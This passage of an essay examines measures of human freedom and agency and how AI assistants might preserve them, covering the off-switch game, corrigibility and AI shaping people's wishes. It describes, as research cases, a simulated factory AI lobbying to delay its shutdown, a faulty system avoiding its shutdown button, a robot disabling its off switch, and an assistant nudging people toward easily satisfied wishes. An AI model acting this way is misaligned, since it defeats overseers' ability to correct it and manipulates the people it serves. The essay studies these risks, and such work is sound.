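They proved that the only consistent ranking that satisfies all three is a simple count of the options, which they called a "naive principle". (Consistent here means transitive, so that if one set ranks at least as high as a second, and the second at least as high as a third, the first ranks at least as high as the third.)

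The rooms illustrate the proof. By the first axiom, {A} and {C} rank equally, so by the third axiom, adding B to both makes {A, B} rank equally with {B, C}. In the same way, {B} ranks equally with {D}, and adding C to both makes {B, C} rank equally with {C, D}. So {A, B} and {C, D} rank equally, although they have no room in common. Repeating these steps shows that all sets of the same size rank equally. The second axiom ranks {A, B} above {A}, and adding C to both ranks {A, B, C} above {A, C}. Since sets of the same size rank equally, any three rooms rank above any two.

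Foster tested which axiom is responsible by weakening the others. If the second axiom requires only that an extra option never reduces freedom, one more ranking becomes possible, in which all sets rank equally. If removing a shared option is also allowed to change the ranking, the possible rankings include some that count options only up to a limit. None of these rankings depends on what the options are, because the first axiom makes all options interchangeable.

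That axiom is hard to accept when the options are very different. In *Freedom of choice*, Klemisch-Ahlert (1993) compares a life with good nutrition and basic liberties to a life of starvation and severe restrictions, and denies that the two should have the same weight. She shows that giving each option its own positive weight and adding up the weights satisfies the other two axioms. But under this rule the life of starvation also has a positive weight, so adding it to a set slightly increases freedom.

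The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen gave a starker example, which adds the option of being beheaded at dawn. *Ranking opportunity sets, indirect utility and indifferences* (Potoms and Lauwers, 2012) reports that Pattanaik and Xu themselves later agreed that this would not normally make anyone freer, and proposed counting only the options that a reasonable person might consider best. Potoms and Lauwers suggest comparing the best option in each set and, if those are equally good, counting how many options tie for best. Both rules exclude the beheading, but they still count fifty nearly identical rooms as fifty options if the rooms are equally good and one of them is best.

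Pattanaik and Xu acknowledged in 1990 that their third axiom ignores how similar the options are. Klemisch-Ahlert addresses this by placing the options in a space of measurable characteristics, where a new option adds freedom only if it lies outside the range the others already cover. Fifty rooms heated to between 20 and 21 degrees then offer no more freedom than the coolest and warmest of them. But if the only rooms are at 5 and 40 degrees, adding one at 20 degrees also adds no freedom under this rule, even though it is the only one most people would want.

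Foster describes a more promising approach that starts from uncertainty about the person's preferences. One set offers at least as much freedom as another if its best option is at least as good under every preference the person might have. An extra copy of a room therefore adds no freedom, but a different kind of room does if the person might want it. This rule leaves some sets unranked, such as {A} and {B} when the person might prefer either option. The economist Kenneth Arrow made it possible to rank these sets by giving each possible preference a probability and averaging the value of a set's best option across those preferences.

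If the person is equally likely to want room A, B or C, and getting the room they want is worth 1, then {A} scores 1/3, {A, B} scores 2/3 and {A, B, C} scores 1. This gives the same ranking as counting the options, which Foster notes can happen when every preference is possible and equally likely. Counting is therefore a reasonable measure when an observer knows nothing about the person's preferences and the options are really different.

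### Capability

Sen's own theory also gives weight to what the options are. *The Capability Approach* (Robeyns and Byskov, 2025) describes capabilities as the things people can do or be if they choose, such as being well nourished, getting an education or travelling, and functionings as the capabilities they have realised. A person who is fasting and a person who has no food both go hungry, but only the first has the capability to eat.

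Sen developed this approach partly in response to theories of justice based on resources. Robeyns gives his example of a disabled person, who needs more and different resources than others to do the same things. Similarly, an open door at the top of a staircase isn't a real opportunity for someone in a wheelchair. Sen also rejected judging well-being by happiness or satisfied preferences alone, because a contented slave would then count as leading a good life.

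As Foster explains, the capabilities that matter to Sen are freedoms to do and be what people value and have reason to value. This excludes being beheaded at dawn and presumably counts fifty nearly identical rooms as one opportunity. But somebody has to decide what people have reason to value. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum specifies a set of central capabilities, while Sen declined to fix a single list. The alternative is to rely on people's own desires, but those may have adapted to bad circumstances. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* points out that the capability approach has to deal with this problem too, because it sometimes amounts to a desire-fulfilment account of well-being.

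Heitzig and Potham took inspiration from Sen for their measure of human power, but they avoid choosing which capabilities are fundamental, citing the difficulty of compiling such a list. Their goal-agnostic approach needs less moral judgement than Sen's, but it has no built-in way to weight goals by importance.

### Five hard cases

These notions give different answers in the following cases:

- The assistant carries a person to room A, which is the room they wanted.
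- One open room becomes fifty nearly identical ones.
- A captive has adapted to captivity and no longer wants to leave.
- Ulysses, in Homer's story, wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them not to release him, however much he begs.
- Someone adds a means of serious self-harm to a person's options.

The table compares these, in order, with a free choice between A and B, a single room, life outside, hearing the song while unbound, and the same options without the means of self-harm.

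| Notion | Carried to A | Fifty rooms | Contented captive | Ulysses | Self-harm option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference satisfaction | No loss | No gain | No loss | Depends on which wish counts | No change if never used |
| Autonomy | Loss, unless requested | No gain | Loss, if captivity shaped the wishes | Gain | Depends on the person's reasons |
| Number of options | Loss | Large gain | Loss | Loss while tied up | Gain |
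| Non-domination | Loss | No change | Loss | No loss if the crew keep to his terms | No loss |
| Capability | Loss | No gain | Loss | Gain | No gain |
| Sense of agency | Probable loss | Unclear | Possibly no loss | Loss while tied up | Unclear |

A captive who wants only what the cell contains can satisfy every wish and may feel fully in control. This is a serious problem for both preference satisfaction and the sense of agency as standards, because an assistant judged by either one could succeed by making people want less.

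Ulysses tied to the mast is an example of how losing options can increase agency. He can do almost nothing while the song lasts, but over the whole voyage the ropes give him a new option, to hear the song and live. During the song, his wish to be free may be far stronger than his earlier wish to be tied up, so an assistant that obeyed his strongest current preference would untie him. The earlier wish is more autonomous, because he formed it knowing what the song would do to him. Pettit objects to interference that a person hasn't licensed, so the crew do not dominate Ulysses as long as he can hold them to his original terms.

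All of this depends on the plan being his own. An assistant that predicted he would be tempted and tied him up without being asked would also save his life, but it would be choosing for him, just as the official chose Jill's career for her.

The self-harm case depends largely on mistakes. If a person never errs and has no wish to use the new option, adding it is harmless. But suppose the option is a third room, and the person picks at random among all three rooms 24% of the time. They will then enter it 8% of the time without wanting to. This is a good reason to keep it out of reach, but if the assistant does so on its own authority, it gains the doorkeeper's power that Pettit objects to. A person who foresees the danger can resolve the conflict as Ulysses did, by asking in advance for a lock or a waiting period.

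### What a measure of agency must settle

To measure agency, we have to decide which goals count. If entering each room is a separate goal, fifty nearly identical rooms provide fifty goals and the measure just counts options again, but if the goal is to be somewhere quiet, they provide only one. Heitzig and Potham require every possible state of the world to belong to at least one goal, which leaves open how finely to divide the goals. They suggest drawing the goals from what language models have learned about people in general, so that the system needs no data about any particular person's goals. This would also help with the captive, who currently wishes for very little.

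A measure also depends on an assumption about how people behave. Foster cites the economist Walter Bossert's objection that Pattanaik and Xu's theorem assumes people fully control their choices and never end up with a bad option by accident. Foster gives examples in which people lack that control. Adding a below-average option makes a set worse if chance picks from it, and extra options can only hurt if a mortal enemy picks.

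Using people's actual behaviour avoids that assumption but can make a lack of interest look like a lack of ability. A contented person who never tries an unlocked door would seem unable to leave. Heitzig and Potham avoid this mistake by modelling how people would behave under each possible goal, so the result depends on how well this person would manage if they wanted to leave.

Heitzig and Potham calculate a person's chances using the policy the assistant is expected to follow, so a door that a friendly assistant will reliably open counts as open. In this respect, their measure is closer to Berlin's idea of freedom than to Pettit's.

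The time horizon can reverse the result, as it does for Ulysses. Heitzig and Potham discount goals that take longer to reach. With a discount factor of 0.9, a goal that a person is certain to reach in ten steps counts for about 0.35. With a much lower factor, the measure would depend on the ropes and hardly at all on the shipwreck.

The last choice is which baseline to measure a loss of agency against. If the assistant finds the captive's door locked and does nothing, the captive has lost no agency compared with the day before. Compared with life outside, the captive has lost a great deal, and leaving the door locked is a failure to help. The day before is much easier to observe, but using it treats every existing restriction as normal. A baseline of what people ought to be able to do would solve this problem, but it requires the same judgement about what people have reason to value that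 Heitzig and Potham tried to avoid.

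## The argument from not knowing what people want

One argument for protecting people's agency starts from doubt about their goals. It has four steps:

1. An assistant cannot be sure what a person wants now or will want later.
2. Many different goals depend on the same general abilities and open options.
3. People can repair a mistake only while they can still notice it and act.
4. Preserving those abilities and options therefore limits the harm that a wrong guess can do.

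The doubt in step 1 is hard to remove because a person's behaviour fits many goals, and people may not know their own goals or may change them. In *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, Ahn and Sarver compare the options people keep open in advance with the choices they later make. They identify the conditions under which people foresee their choices correctly or completely overlook a taste they turn out to have. Someone who overlooks a taste might sincerely tell an assistant to leave room C blocked, then want C an hour later.

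But step 1 is true whether the assistant's doubt is 1% or 60%, and the rest of the argument depends heavily on how large that doubt is.

### When a larger menu helps

The part of step 2 about open options has a precise version in economics. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a set of options now and one item from it later. A person has a preference for flexibility if they rank every set at least as high as each of its subsets. Kreps showed that, given one further condition, such people behave as if they were unsure of their future tastes and valued a set $A$ at

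$$U(A) = \sum_{t} p_t \max_{x \in A} u_t(x)$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability of having taste $t$, and $u_t(x)$ is the value of item $x$ to someone with that taste. Arrow used the same average to rank sets of options. Adding an item can never lower this average, so a person who chooses reliably never loses from a larger set.

The same arithmetic applies if the person knows what they want and only the assistant is unsure. The gain comes entirely from leaving the final choice to someone who knows the person's taste. Suppose the assistant thinks the person wants room A with probability 0.6 and room B with probability 0.4, and the right room is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Leaving both rooms open is worth 1, because the person will choose the right one. If the assistant made the choice, {A, B} would be worth 0.6, the same as {A} alone.

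General abilities such as walking, remembering and earning money are useful for most goals, but it is harder to prove that protecting them helps on average. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* proves that, over a long enough horizon, increasing the influence of people's actions raises a lower bound on their average reward. The proof assumes that people are Boltzmann choosers, that their goals are spread evenly over all possible states, and that they can eventually reach any state. The room example violates the last assumption, because a person who enters a room stays there. Real goals are also far from evenly spread, since many more people want to be fed than want their chairs upside down.

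Larger menus can also hurt people who feel temptation. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, describe someone who prefers a vegetarian lunch in the morning but will crave a hamburger by lunchtime. They value a menu at

$$U(A) = \max_{x \in A}\left[u(x) + v(x)\right] - \max_{y \in A} v(y)$$

The function $u$ gives the value of each option when nothing else is on the menu, and $v$ measures how tempting that option is at the moment of choice. The person picks the option with the highest $u + v$. The cost of self-control is the difference in $v$ between the most tempting option and the one chosen.

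Suppose $u$ is 4 for the vegetarian dish and 1 for the hamburger, while $v$ is 0 for the dish and 2 for the hamburger. At a vegetarian restaurant, lunch is worth 4. If both are on the menu, the person still picks the vegetarian dish, but resisting the hamburger subtracts 2 from the value of lunch, leaving 2. If $v$ were 5 for the hamburger, the person would give in and lunch would be worth 1, the same as if the hamburger were the only option.

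*Temptation with Uncertain Normative Preferences* (Stovall, 2013) models people who are both tempted and unsure what is best for them. Suppose the person may go for a long run before lunch, which would make the hamburger the better meal and swap the two values of $u$. With $v$ at 2 for the hamburger, booking the vegetarian restaurant is better only if the chance that they don't run is above 60%.

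Mistakes limit the benefit of extra options in a similar way. With three rooms open and $\beta = 2$, a person who wants one of them finds it 79% of the time. Opening a fourth room, D, lowers this to 71% but gives people who want D a chance to reach it. On average, opening D helps only if the probability that the person wants it is above about 10%. If the person instead slips at random 24% of the time, this threshold falls to about 2%. So for people who make mistakes, step 2 covers only options they have a reasonable chance of wanting.

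### When to carry the person to room A

Keeping options open has a cost when the assistant's guess is right. Suppose the assistant has cleared C, so that all three rooms are open, and believes with probability $p$ that the person wants A. If it leaves the choice to the person, they reach the right room 79% of the time, whichever room that is. If it carries them to A, they end up in the right room with probability $p$. Carrying therefore gives better immediate results only if

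$$p > \frac{e^{2}}{e^{2} + 2} \approx 0.79$$

Below that level, leaving the doors open is better on average. Above it, step 4 still holds in a narrower sense. Leaving the doors open gives the person a 79% chance of success whatever they want, while carrying gives them no chance if the guess is wrong. An assistant that cares more about bad outcomes than about the average might accept a somewhat lower average success rate to avoid that risk.

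The calculation also assumes that $p$ is well calibrated, meaning that people want A in 90% of the cases where the assistant's probability is 0.9. If they want A in only 70% of those cases, the assistant will carry them to A and do worse than if it had left them alone. The error is hard to detect, because someone who was carried to A never shows which door they would have chosen. To check its calibration, the assistant would have to ask people afterwards or sometimes let them choose even when it is confident.

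The break-even point is higher if carrying people also takes away their later choices. Suppose people who walk into a room can choose again the next day, but people whom the assistant carries to A cannot leave. Suppose also that each person has a 30% chance of wanting a different room by then, with the other two rooms equally likely, and that the second day counts 0.9 times as much as the first. Carrying is then better only if $p$ is above about 0.91.

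People can also learn by choosing. If practice raises $\beta$ from 2 to 3, the person's success rate with three rooms rises from 79% to 91%, but someone the assistant always carries gets no practice. Choosing for oneself may also have value in itself. If that value is $w$, on a scale where the right room is worth 1, the break-even point in the one-day case becomes $0.79 + w$. When $w$ is above 0.21, carrying the person isn't justified even if the assistant is certain which room is right. For someone who is exhausted and would rather not decide, $w$ could be negative.

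The assistant could also offer to carry the person to A and wait for an answer. At $\beta = 2$, someone who wants a different room refuses 88% of the time and then finds the right door 79% of the time, for an overall success rate of 69%. The Boltzmann model assumes that people compare options as if they would act perfectly afterwards, so someone who wants A is indifferent between riding and walking and accepts half the time. Their overall success rate is 89%.

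| Probability that the person wants A | Leave the choice open | Offer and wait | Carry to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

Offering gives the best result when $p$ is between about 0.47 and 0.87. It uses both the assistant's guess and the person's knowledge of their own goal, even though the person's answer is unreliable.

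### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse a more general version of this offer. A robot is considering an action whose value to a human, $U$, is uncertain to the robot. It has three possible moves:

- It can act immediately, which gives the human $U$.
- It can switch itself off, which gives 0.
- It can tell the human what it plans to do and wait. The human then either lets it act, which gives $U$, or switches it off, which gives 0.

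The robot aims to maximise the human's utility, $U$. Acting immediately has an expected value of $\mathbb{E}[U]$. If the robot waits, a rational human who knows $U$ will switch it off only when the action would do harm, so waiting is worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)]$. This is never less than the value of acting or switching off, and it is strictly greater than both if the robot thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative. Even a confident robot therefore has a reason to keep its off switch working.

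The robot has to treat the human's decision as evidence about $U$. If it assumed the human would turn it off at random half the time, waiting would be worth half of $\mathbb{E}[U]$, and it would do at least as well by acting or switching itself off.

The reason to wait is weaker if the human can make mistakes. Suppose an action is worth 10 if the human wants it and −20 if not, and the human decides wrongly at a fixed rate.

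| Robot's probability that the human wants the action | Value of acting | Value of waiting if the human never errs | Error rate above which acting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

A robot that is 80% sure should defer even to a human who is wrong a quarter of the time, but one that is 99% sure should ignore a human who is wrong one time in thirty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a completely certain robot has no reason to defer to a human who might be wrong.

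They also analyse a human who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, as in the Boltzmann model. If the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the human allows the action, and its slope $\pi'(U)$ measures how strongly the decision depends on the action's value. $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of the human's information, which grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is the loss overruling would cause if the human did it at random.

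Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has, not when it is as uncertain as possible. An overconfident robot is hard to correct, but too much uncertainty makes it ineffective, and the loss from adding uncertainty grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, object that the original analysis finds the robot's best action only under unrealistic assumptions about the robot's beliefs and the human's errors, and they provide a fully game-theoretic version. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models a robot that estimates the human's utilities from a message about their preferences. In this model too, the robot never disables its off switch if the human is fully rational. If the human is boundedly rational,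 the robot leaves the switch enabled only when it is uncertain.

A more important limitation is that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about $U$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs elsewhere and then decide for itself.

### Repairing mistakes, and corrigibility

Step 3 is slightly too strong, because friends, courts or the assistant itself can sometimes repair a mistake that the person cannot. In the hall, a person can get B unlocked if the assistant responds to requests, but cannot undo being carried to a room they can't leave. Noticing a mistake is also not always enough. Holtman (2020) warns in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* that people might not survive the discovery of a loophole in an advanced system's goals.

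With an AI system, people may need to repair the system itself. A corrigible system does not resist when authorised people try to change its goals or shut it down. Holtman lists five conditions that Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015 for a system with a shutdown button. The system should:

- shut down when somebody presses the button
- have no incentive to prevent this
- have no incentive to cause it
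- build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands
- otherwise do its normal job.

Holtman uses a simulated car factory to show why a system might violate the second condition. The system running the factory gets a reward of 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car until people press a button to stop petrol production. After that, it loses 2 for each petrol car. Without interference, people press the button after six steps, but the system can use a tenth of its capacity to lobby for a delay. When each step of lobbying delayed the button press by two steps, the system kept lobbying and people never pressed the button during the factory's lifetime.

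In another set of simulations, raising the reward for electric cars after the button press to exactly 2 stopped the lobbying. At 2.5, the system lobbied for an earlier press. Holtman has the system calculate the right compensation itself when people press the button. He proves that this satisfies all five conditions in a large class of non-hostile environments. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can do so across a class of environments in which the system can, among other things, rewire its own reward. It proposes separate objectives in a fixed order of priority, with safety ahead of the task. Heitzig and Potham instead expect corrigibility to follow from an objective of preserving human power.

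The off-switch game offers yet another route, in which the system accepts correction because it is uncertain about the human's goals. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that this can fail if the system has the wrong model of what the human might want. (CIRL is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the original name for assistance games.)

In his example, a system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$. Only the human knows $\theta$, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In one case in ten, a programming error flips a sign and the system calculates $2 + 52\theta$ instead. The faulty system values the risky action at 2 or 54, so nothing it learns about $\theta$ can make it prefer the safe action, or a shutdown worth 0. Its uncertainty about $\theta$ therefore no longer gives it a reason to defer. The human loses 50 in the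 5% of cases where the system is faulty and $\theta$ is 1. This loss makes the expected result negative, since no outcome is worth more than 2.

Hard-coding the system to obey a shutdown command helps. The human can order the safe action and press the shutdown button if the system starts on the risky one. A working system then earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9. But a faulty system will avoid the states in which the button works if it can, and the loss then returns.

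Carey also considers rewarding the system for accepting shutdown. A large reward makes it shut down even when it is working properly. A reward equal to what it would otherwise expect to get works only if avoiding the button has a small drawback. If avoiding the button brings even a small benefit, the system avoids it. The theorems about the off-switch game are still correct, but they assume that the system's beliefs are correct, and people most need a shutdown button when those beliefs are wrong.

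### How obedient an assistant should be

A system with a good model of what people want can do better than always obeying them. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) model a human who gives orders and a robot that decides whether to follow them. A robot that correctly updates its beliefs about the human's preferences, and chooses the best action given those beliefs, does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. Always obeying is optimal only if the human is rational. The more mistakes the human makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, but it also learns more slowly because the orders are less informative.

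The result can reverse if the model omits something the human cares about. Suppose the assistant's model includes each room's temperature and size but not its noise level. Room A is small and cold, room C is large and hot, and room B is halfway between them on both measures. If the assistant scores rooms by a weighted sum of temperature and size, no choice of weights makes B the single best room, so someone who orders B because it is quiet seems to have made a mistake. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models lacked relevant features were less obedient than they should have been and sometimes did worse than blindly obedient robots. Robots whose models had irrelevant extra features were more obedient than necessary but still did better than blindly obedient ones.

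Milli and colleagues propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys every order for an initial period and calculates, for each one, whether it would have obeyed if that had been the first order it received. If its model is adequate, a robot that uses the preferences that best explain the order should nearly always find that it would have obeyed. If it finds that it often would have disobeyed, it continues to obey after the initial period. With a ten-order trial period, the test improved results when features were missing and did not worsen later results when the model was adequate.

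Carey replies that a system that detects some kinds of error is still incorrigible with respect to the others. Even so, much of the practical advice in the two papers is the same. Milli and colleagues want robots eventually to decide intelligently when to obey, but to err on the side of obedience for now.

### Paternalism and neglect

Critics could call an assistant paternalistic for protecting people's options, since it acts on its own view of what is good for them. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* compares a good assistant to a good parent, who helps a child make decisions instead of prescribing the best outcome, but adults may not want an assistant to act like their parent.

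The objection is strongest when someone wants to give up options. A person who spends their savings on training as a violinist gives up many other options for one goal. An assistant that blocked the payment would preserve those options by overriding the person's choice. But the four-step argument does not support blocking the payment, because it is about limiting the harm from the assistant's guesses about what people want, and here the person has told it. The assistant could ask once whether they are sure, then help them pay.

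Temptation gives paternalists a better case. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, removing the hamburger from the menu makes the person unambiguously better off. In an older model by Strotz, the person has different preferences in the morning and at lunchtime, so removing an option is never a clear gain. But Gul and Pesendorfer identify temptation from the person's own choices between menus. Someone who chooses the vegetarian restaurant in the morning has shown that they want the smaller menu, and the assistant can book a table for them. The assistant has no such evidence about people who never asked for fewer options.

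The opposite charge is that the assistant neglects people by leaving them to fail for fear of guessing wrong. If the assistant is 95% sure that the person wants A, leaving them to find it lowers their chance of success by 16 percentage points compared with carrying them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch, because the car's task is clear and a toddler cannot judge whether something is wrong. They add that this reasoning clearly would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

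One reply is that an assistant can protect people's agency by helping them, for example by clearing C, giving directions or carrying someone who asks. The toddler's later agency depends far more on arriving safely than on having a switch, and a parent can hold the switch instead.

But any assistant could claim that overruling someone now will protect their agency later. The claim depends on a judgement about the person's competence, which may be no more reliable than the assistant's guess about their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an observer cannot tell mistakes from unusual goals by behaviour alone. An assistant that is too sure people want A will treat every visit to B as an error and conclude that the visitor makes many mistakes. In the off-switch game, both its confidence and the visitor's apparent error rate would then give it less reason to defer. The assistant therefore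 needs evidence of people's competence that does not depend on whether they agree with the assistant, such as their age or whether they can explain what the choice involves.

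## The argument from AI systems changing what people want

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew argue that a person can lose agency even if an assistant knows exactly what they intend and never lies, because the assistant's behaviour affects what they go on to want. This differs from the argument from uncertainty, which treats a person's goals as facts that the assistant doesn't fully know. Mitelut and colleagues argue that it is not enough for a system to be intent-aligned, meaning that people would judge its actions to be consistent with their intentions and goals.

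### How a system can gain from easier wishes

The argument's first premise is that outside forces shape intentions. Kanwal and Tran (2026) collect evidence for this from psychology and economics in *Constructive Alignment*. After choosing between two options, people often come to value the chosen one more and the rejected one less, especially if their initial preference was weak. They also favour a medical treatment more when doctors describe its results as chances of survival instead of chances of death, even though the probabilities are the same. So an assistant that only asks which room someone wants can still affect the answer by how it describes the rooms.

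The second premise is that people are bad at noticing when they have lost control, because they can still feel in control. Mitelut and colleagues suggest that evolution gave people this feeling as a stand-in for real control. The feeling worked well enough while people's intentions served their well-being, but the researchers find no biological or psychological mechanism that would protect people from a system that separated the two.

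The third premise is that a system rewarded for approval can increase its reward by making people easier to satisfy. Suppose people are equally likely to want room A, B or C and never pick the wrong door. The assistant scores 1 if the person ends up in the room they want at the end, minus a penalty for its effort. If it leaves C blocked, it scores 0.67 on average. If it clears C, with a penalty of 0.2, it scores 0.8. If it can talk everyone into wanting A, with a penalty of 0.05, it scores 0.95. It doesn't have to lie, because A may really have better light, and the assistant can avoid mentioning the view from C.

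Everyone in this example gets what they want, so a test of preference satisfaction would find nothing wrong. The system also has no desire for power. However, if changing people's minds cost more than 0.2, the assistant would do better to clear C. The premises therefore show that some systems will have an incentive to change people's minds, and whether a given system acts on it depends on its training and abilities. The 2023 preprint says that, from the start, designers need to separate the preservation of agency from a system's other objectives. The peer-reviewed version, *Position* (2024), says only that they may need to, which seems closer to what the premises support.

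### Teachers and friends change goals too

Influencing people's goals can't be wrong in itself. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools deliberately teach values such as fairness and self-control, and that public health programmes try to change smokers' preferences. A person nobody had ever influenced would have very few goals to protect. The argument therefore needs a way to distinguish an assistant that talks people into A from a good teacher.

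Kanwal and Tran propose conditions on how preferences change over time, including that the person endorses the changes on reflection, that the changes rest on sound knowledge, and that manipulation is limited. The first condition has the same problem as Jill's preference for teaching, because a sufficiently persuasive influence can also produce the endorsement. The second is easier to apply. A music teacher gives reasons that the pupil can check, and the pupil can go on to hear other music and other teachers, whereas the assistant's praise of A works only while the person hears nothing good about C.

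Another difference is what the influencer gains. Good teaching often makes people harder to satisfy, since someone who has studied the violin hears more wrong notes. A system rewarded for approval has an incentive to make people easier to satisfy. This difference doesn't always separate people from machines, because flatterers have the same incentive and a music service might do well by developing its users' taste. But it suggests examining what a system's training rewards, which is easier than judging whether a particular wish is authentic.

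### A formula for preserving agency

Mitelut and colleagues propose that the system calculate a person's agency explicitly. They start with a set of goals $g_1, \dots, g_k$ and let $f(g_i, t)$ be the contribution of goal $i$ to the person's agency at time $t$. Total agency is the sum

$$F_t = \sum_{i=1}^{k} f(g_i, t)$$

A plain sum would let the system sacrifice one goal to improve another. They therefore multiply each term by a factor that depends on whether action $a$ has made that goal less attainable:

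$$K'(F_t, a) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} U_i(a)\, f(g_i, t+1), \qquad U_i(a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f(g_i, t+1) \ge f(g_i, t) \\ \zeta_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The designer chooses the penalty $\zeta_i$, which can be as low as minus infinity if no loss is acceptable. The system adds this quantity to the ordinary reward $R(a)$ and picks the action with the best total. The paper's formula takes a minimum, but if reward and agency are both good, it has to be a maximum. A longer version adds up the agency of everyone the action affects.

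The formula leaves $f$ open. In the room example, we can let it be the person's chance of reaching each room if they want it. For someone who never makes mistakes, waiting scores 2, clearing C scores 3 and locking B scores 1, which is the order most people would expect. The order changes for a Boltzmann chooser with $\beta = 2$:

| What the assistant does | Chance of reaching A, B, C | No penalty (ζ = 1) | ζ = 0 | ζ = −1 |
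|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | 0.88, 0.88, 0 | 1.76 | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| Clears C | 0.79, 0.79, 0.79 | 2.36 | 0.79 | −0.79 |
| Locks B | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With either penalty, locking B scores higher than clearing C. Clearing C opens a third door, which makes A and B slightly harder to find, so the penalty applies to both. Locking B destroys a goal completely, but the formula then multiplies the penalty by zero. If $\zeta$ is minus infinity, that product is undefined. The problem arises because the penalty applies to what remains of a goal, not to what the person has lost. Subtracting a multiple of each loss from $F$ would fix this. Clearing C would then beat waiting unless the multiple was above about 3.2, and locking B would always come last.

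A harder problem is that $f$ requires a judgement about what is good for people. Mitelut and colleagues restrict the goals to those aimed at well-being, so somebody has to decide which goals qualify and how much each one counts. If a designer gave A ten times the weight of B, the system might lock B to make A easier to find, and its measure of agency would then reflect the designer's opinion about where people should go. One reply is that saying people should be able to reach several rooms takes less knowledge than saying which room is best. This is fair if the weights are roughly equal, although equal weights don't solve the problem of the fifty similar rooms.

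Adding a penalty for lost agency to the task reward also doesn't really keep the two objectives separate. If the penalty is finite, a large enough reward can outweigh any loss of agency. An infinite penalty would stop the system from helping someone train as a violinist if the training made a career in medicine even slightly less attainable. The strict order of priority in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* would separate the objectives properly, but if agency came first, even a trivial loss of it would outweigh any benefit.

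### How options disappear in the simulation

Mitelut and colleagues also simulated a person who repeatedly chooses among four actions. The actions pay off with different probabilities but are equally good in the long run, so the person has no reason to favour any of them. The person learns by temporal-difference learning, in which each experience moves an estimate part of the way towards what actually happened. For repeated choices among the same options, the simplest version of the rule is

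$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \alpha\,[\,r - Q(a)\,]$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received and $\alpha$ is a learning rate between 0 and 1. If $\alpha$ is 0.1 and an action with an estimated value of 0.5 yields a reward of 1, the estimate rises to 0.55 and the person becomes more likely to choose that action again.

The values of the actions drift randomly over time. An AI system works out which action is currently best for the person, suggests it and slightly raises its value. The person then chooses it more often and learns to value it more, which makes the system more likely to suggest it again. In one version, the system's influence was only 1/200 as strong as the random drift. Even so, over 10,000 steps the person came to choose a single action almost exclusively and received much more reward than without the system.

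Such a weak influence can matter because random changes mostly cancel out, while nudges in the same direction add up. After 10,000 random steps of size 1, a value has typically moved about 100 from where it started. If 10,000 nudges of size 1/200 all favour the same action, they move it by 50. One proposed safeguard has the system work from the person's original values instead of updating its knowledge of them. In the simulation this made little difference, presumably because the system kept nudging.

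The simulated system understands the person's values perfectly and has no goals of its own, so the result supports the claim that neither misunderstanding nor power-seeking is necessary. But it shows only what can happen under the simulation's rules, in which the person never gets bored and has no friends who recommend something else. The other three actions also remain available. The person loses the inclination to choose them, whereas $F$ is about what the person could attain. If the person could return to the other actions at any time, Berlin would say that all the doors were still open. The person loses options in his sense only if neglecting those actions eventually makes them unavailable, for example because skills fade or shops shut. Otherwise the person resembles the contented captive, except that the person is free to leave.

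### Would proper alignment be enough?

One could object that a system that behaved like this was never properly aligned. Few people want an assistant to steer them toward wishes that are easy to satisfy. A system that followed their considered intentions, meaning what they would want if they understood how it was going to change them, would leave their wishes alone. On this view, people value their agency, and a system that learned their values correctly would protect it without a separate formula.

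This seems right as a point about what alignment should mean. Mitelut and colleagues reply that agency needs priority over other values, because a system that balances many objectives will keep sacrificing some for others that are easier to satisfy. They add that human values are flexible, so people may not object to the result. The second point is stronger, because a system has to estimate people's considered intentions from what they say and do, and it may already be influencing both. Asking people in advance which kinds of influence they accept would help, as it did for Ulysses, but only with influences they can foresee.

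The preprint starts from the premise that people don't notice when they lose control, and draws the more radical conclusion that AI systems, not humans, must increasingly judge how actions affect human agency. This would avoid relying on human judgements that the system has shaped, but it would also remove the people who could correct a mistaken $f$. Carey's example of a flipped sign applies too, since a faulty system would be confident in its own assessment of everyone's agency.

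### What happens in real conversations

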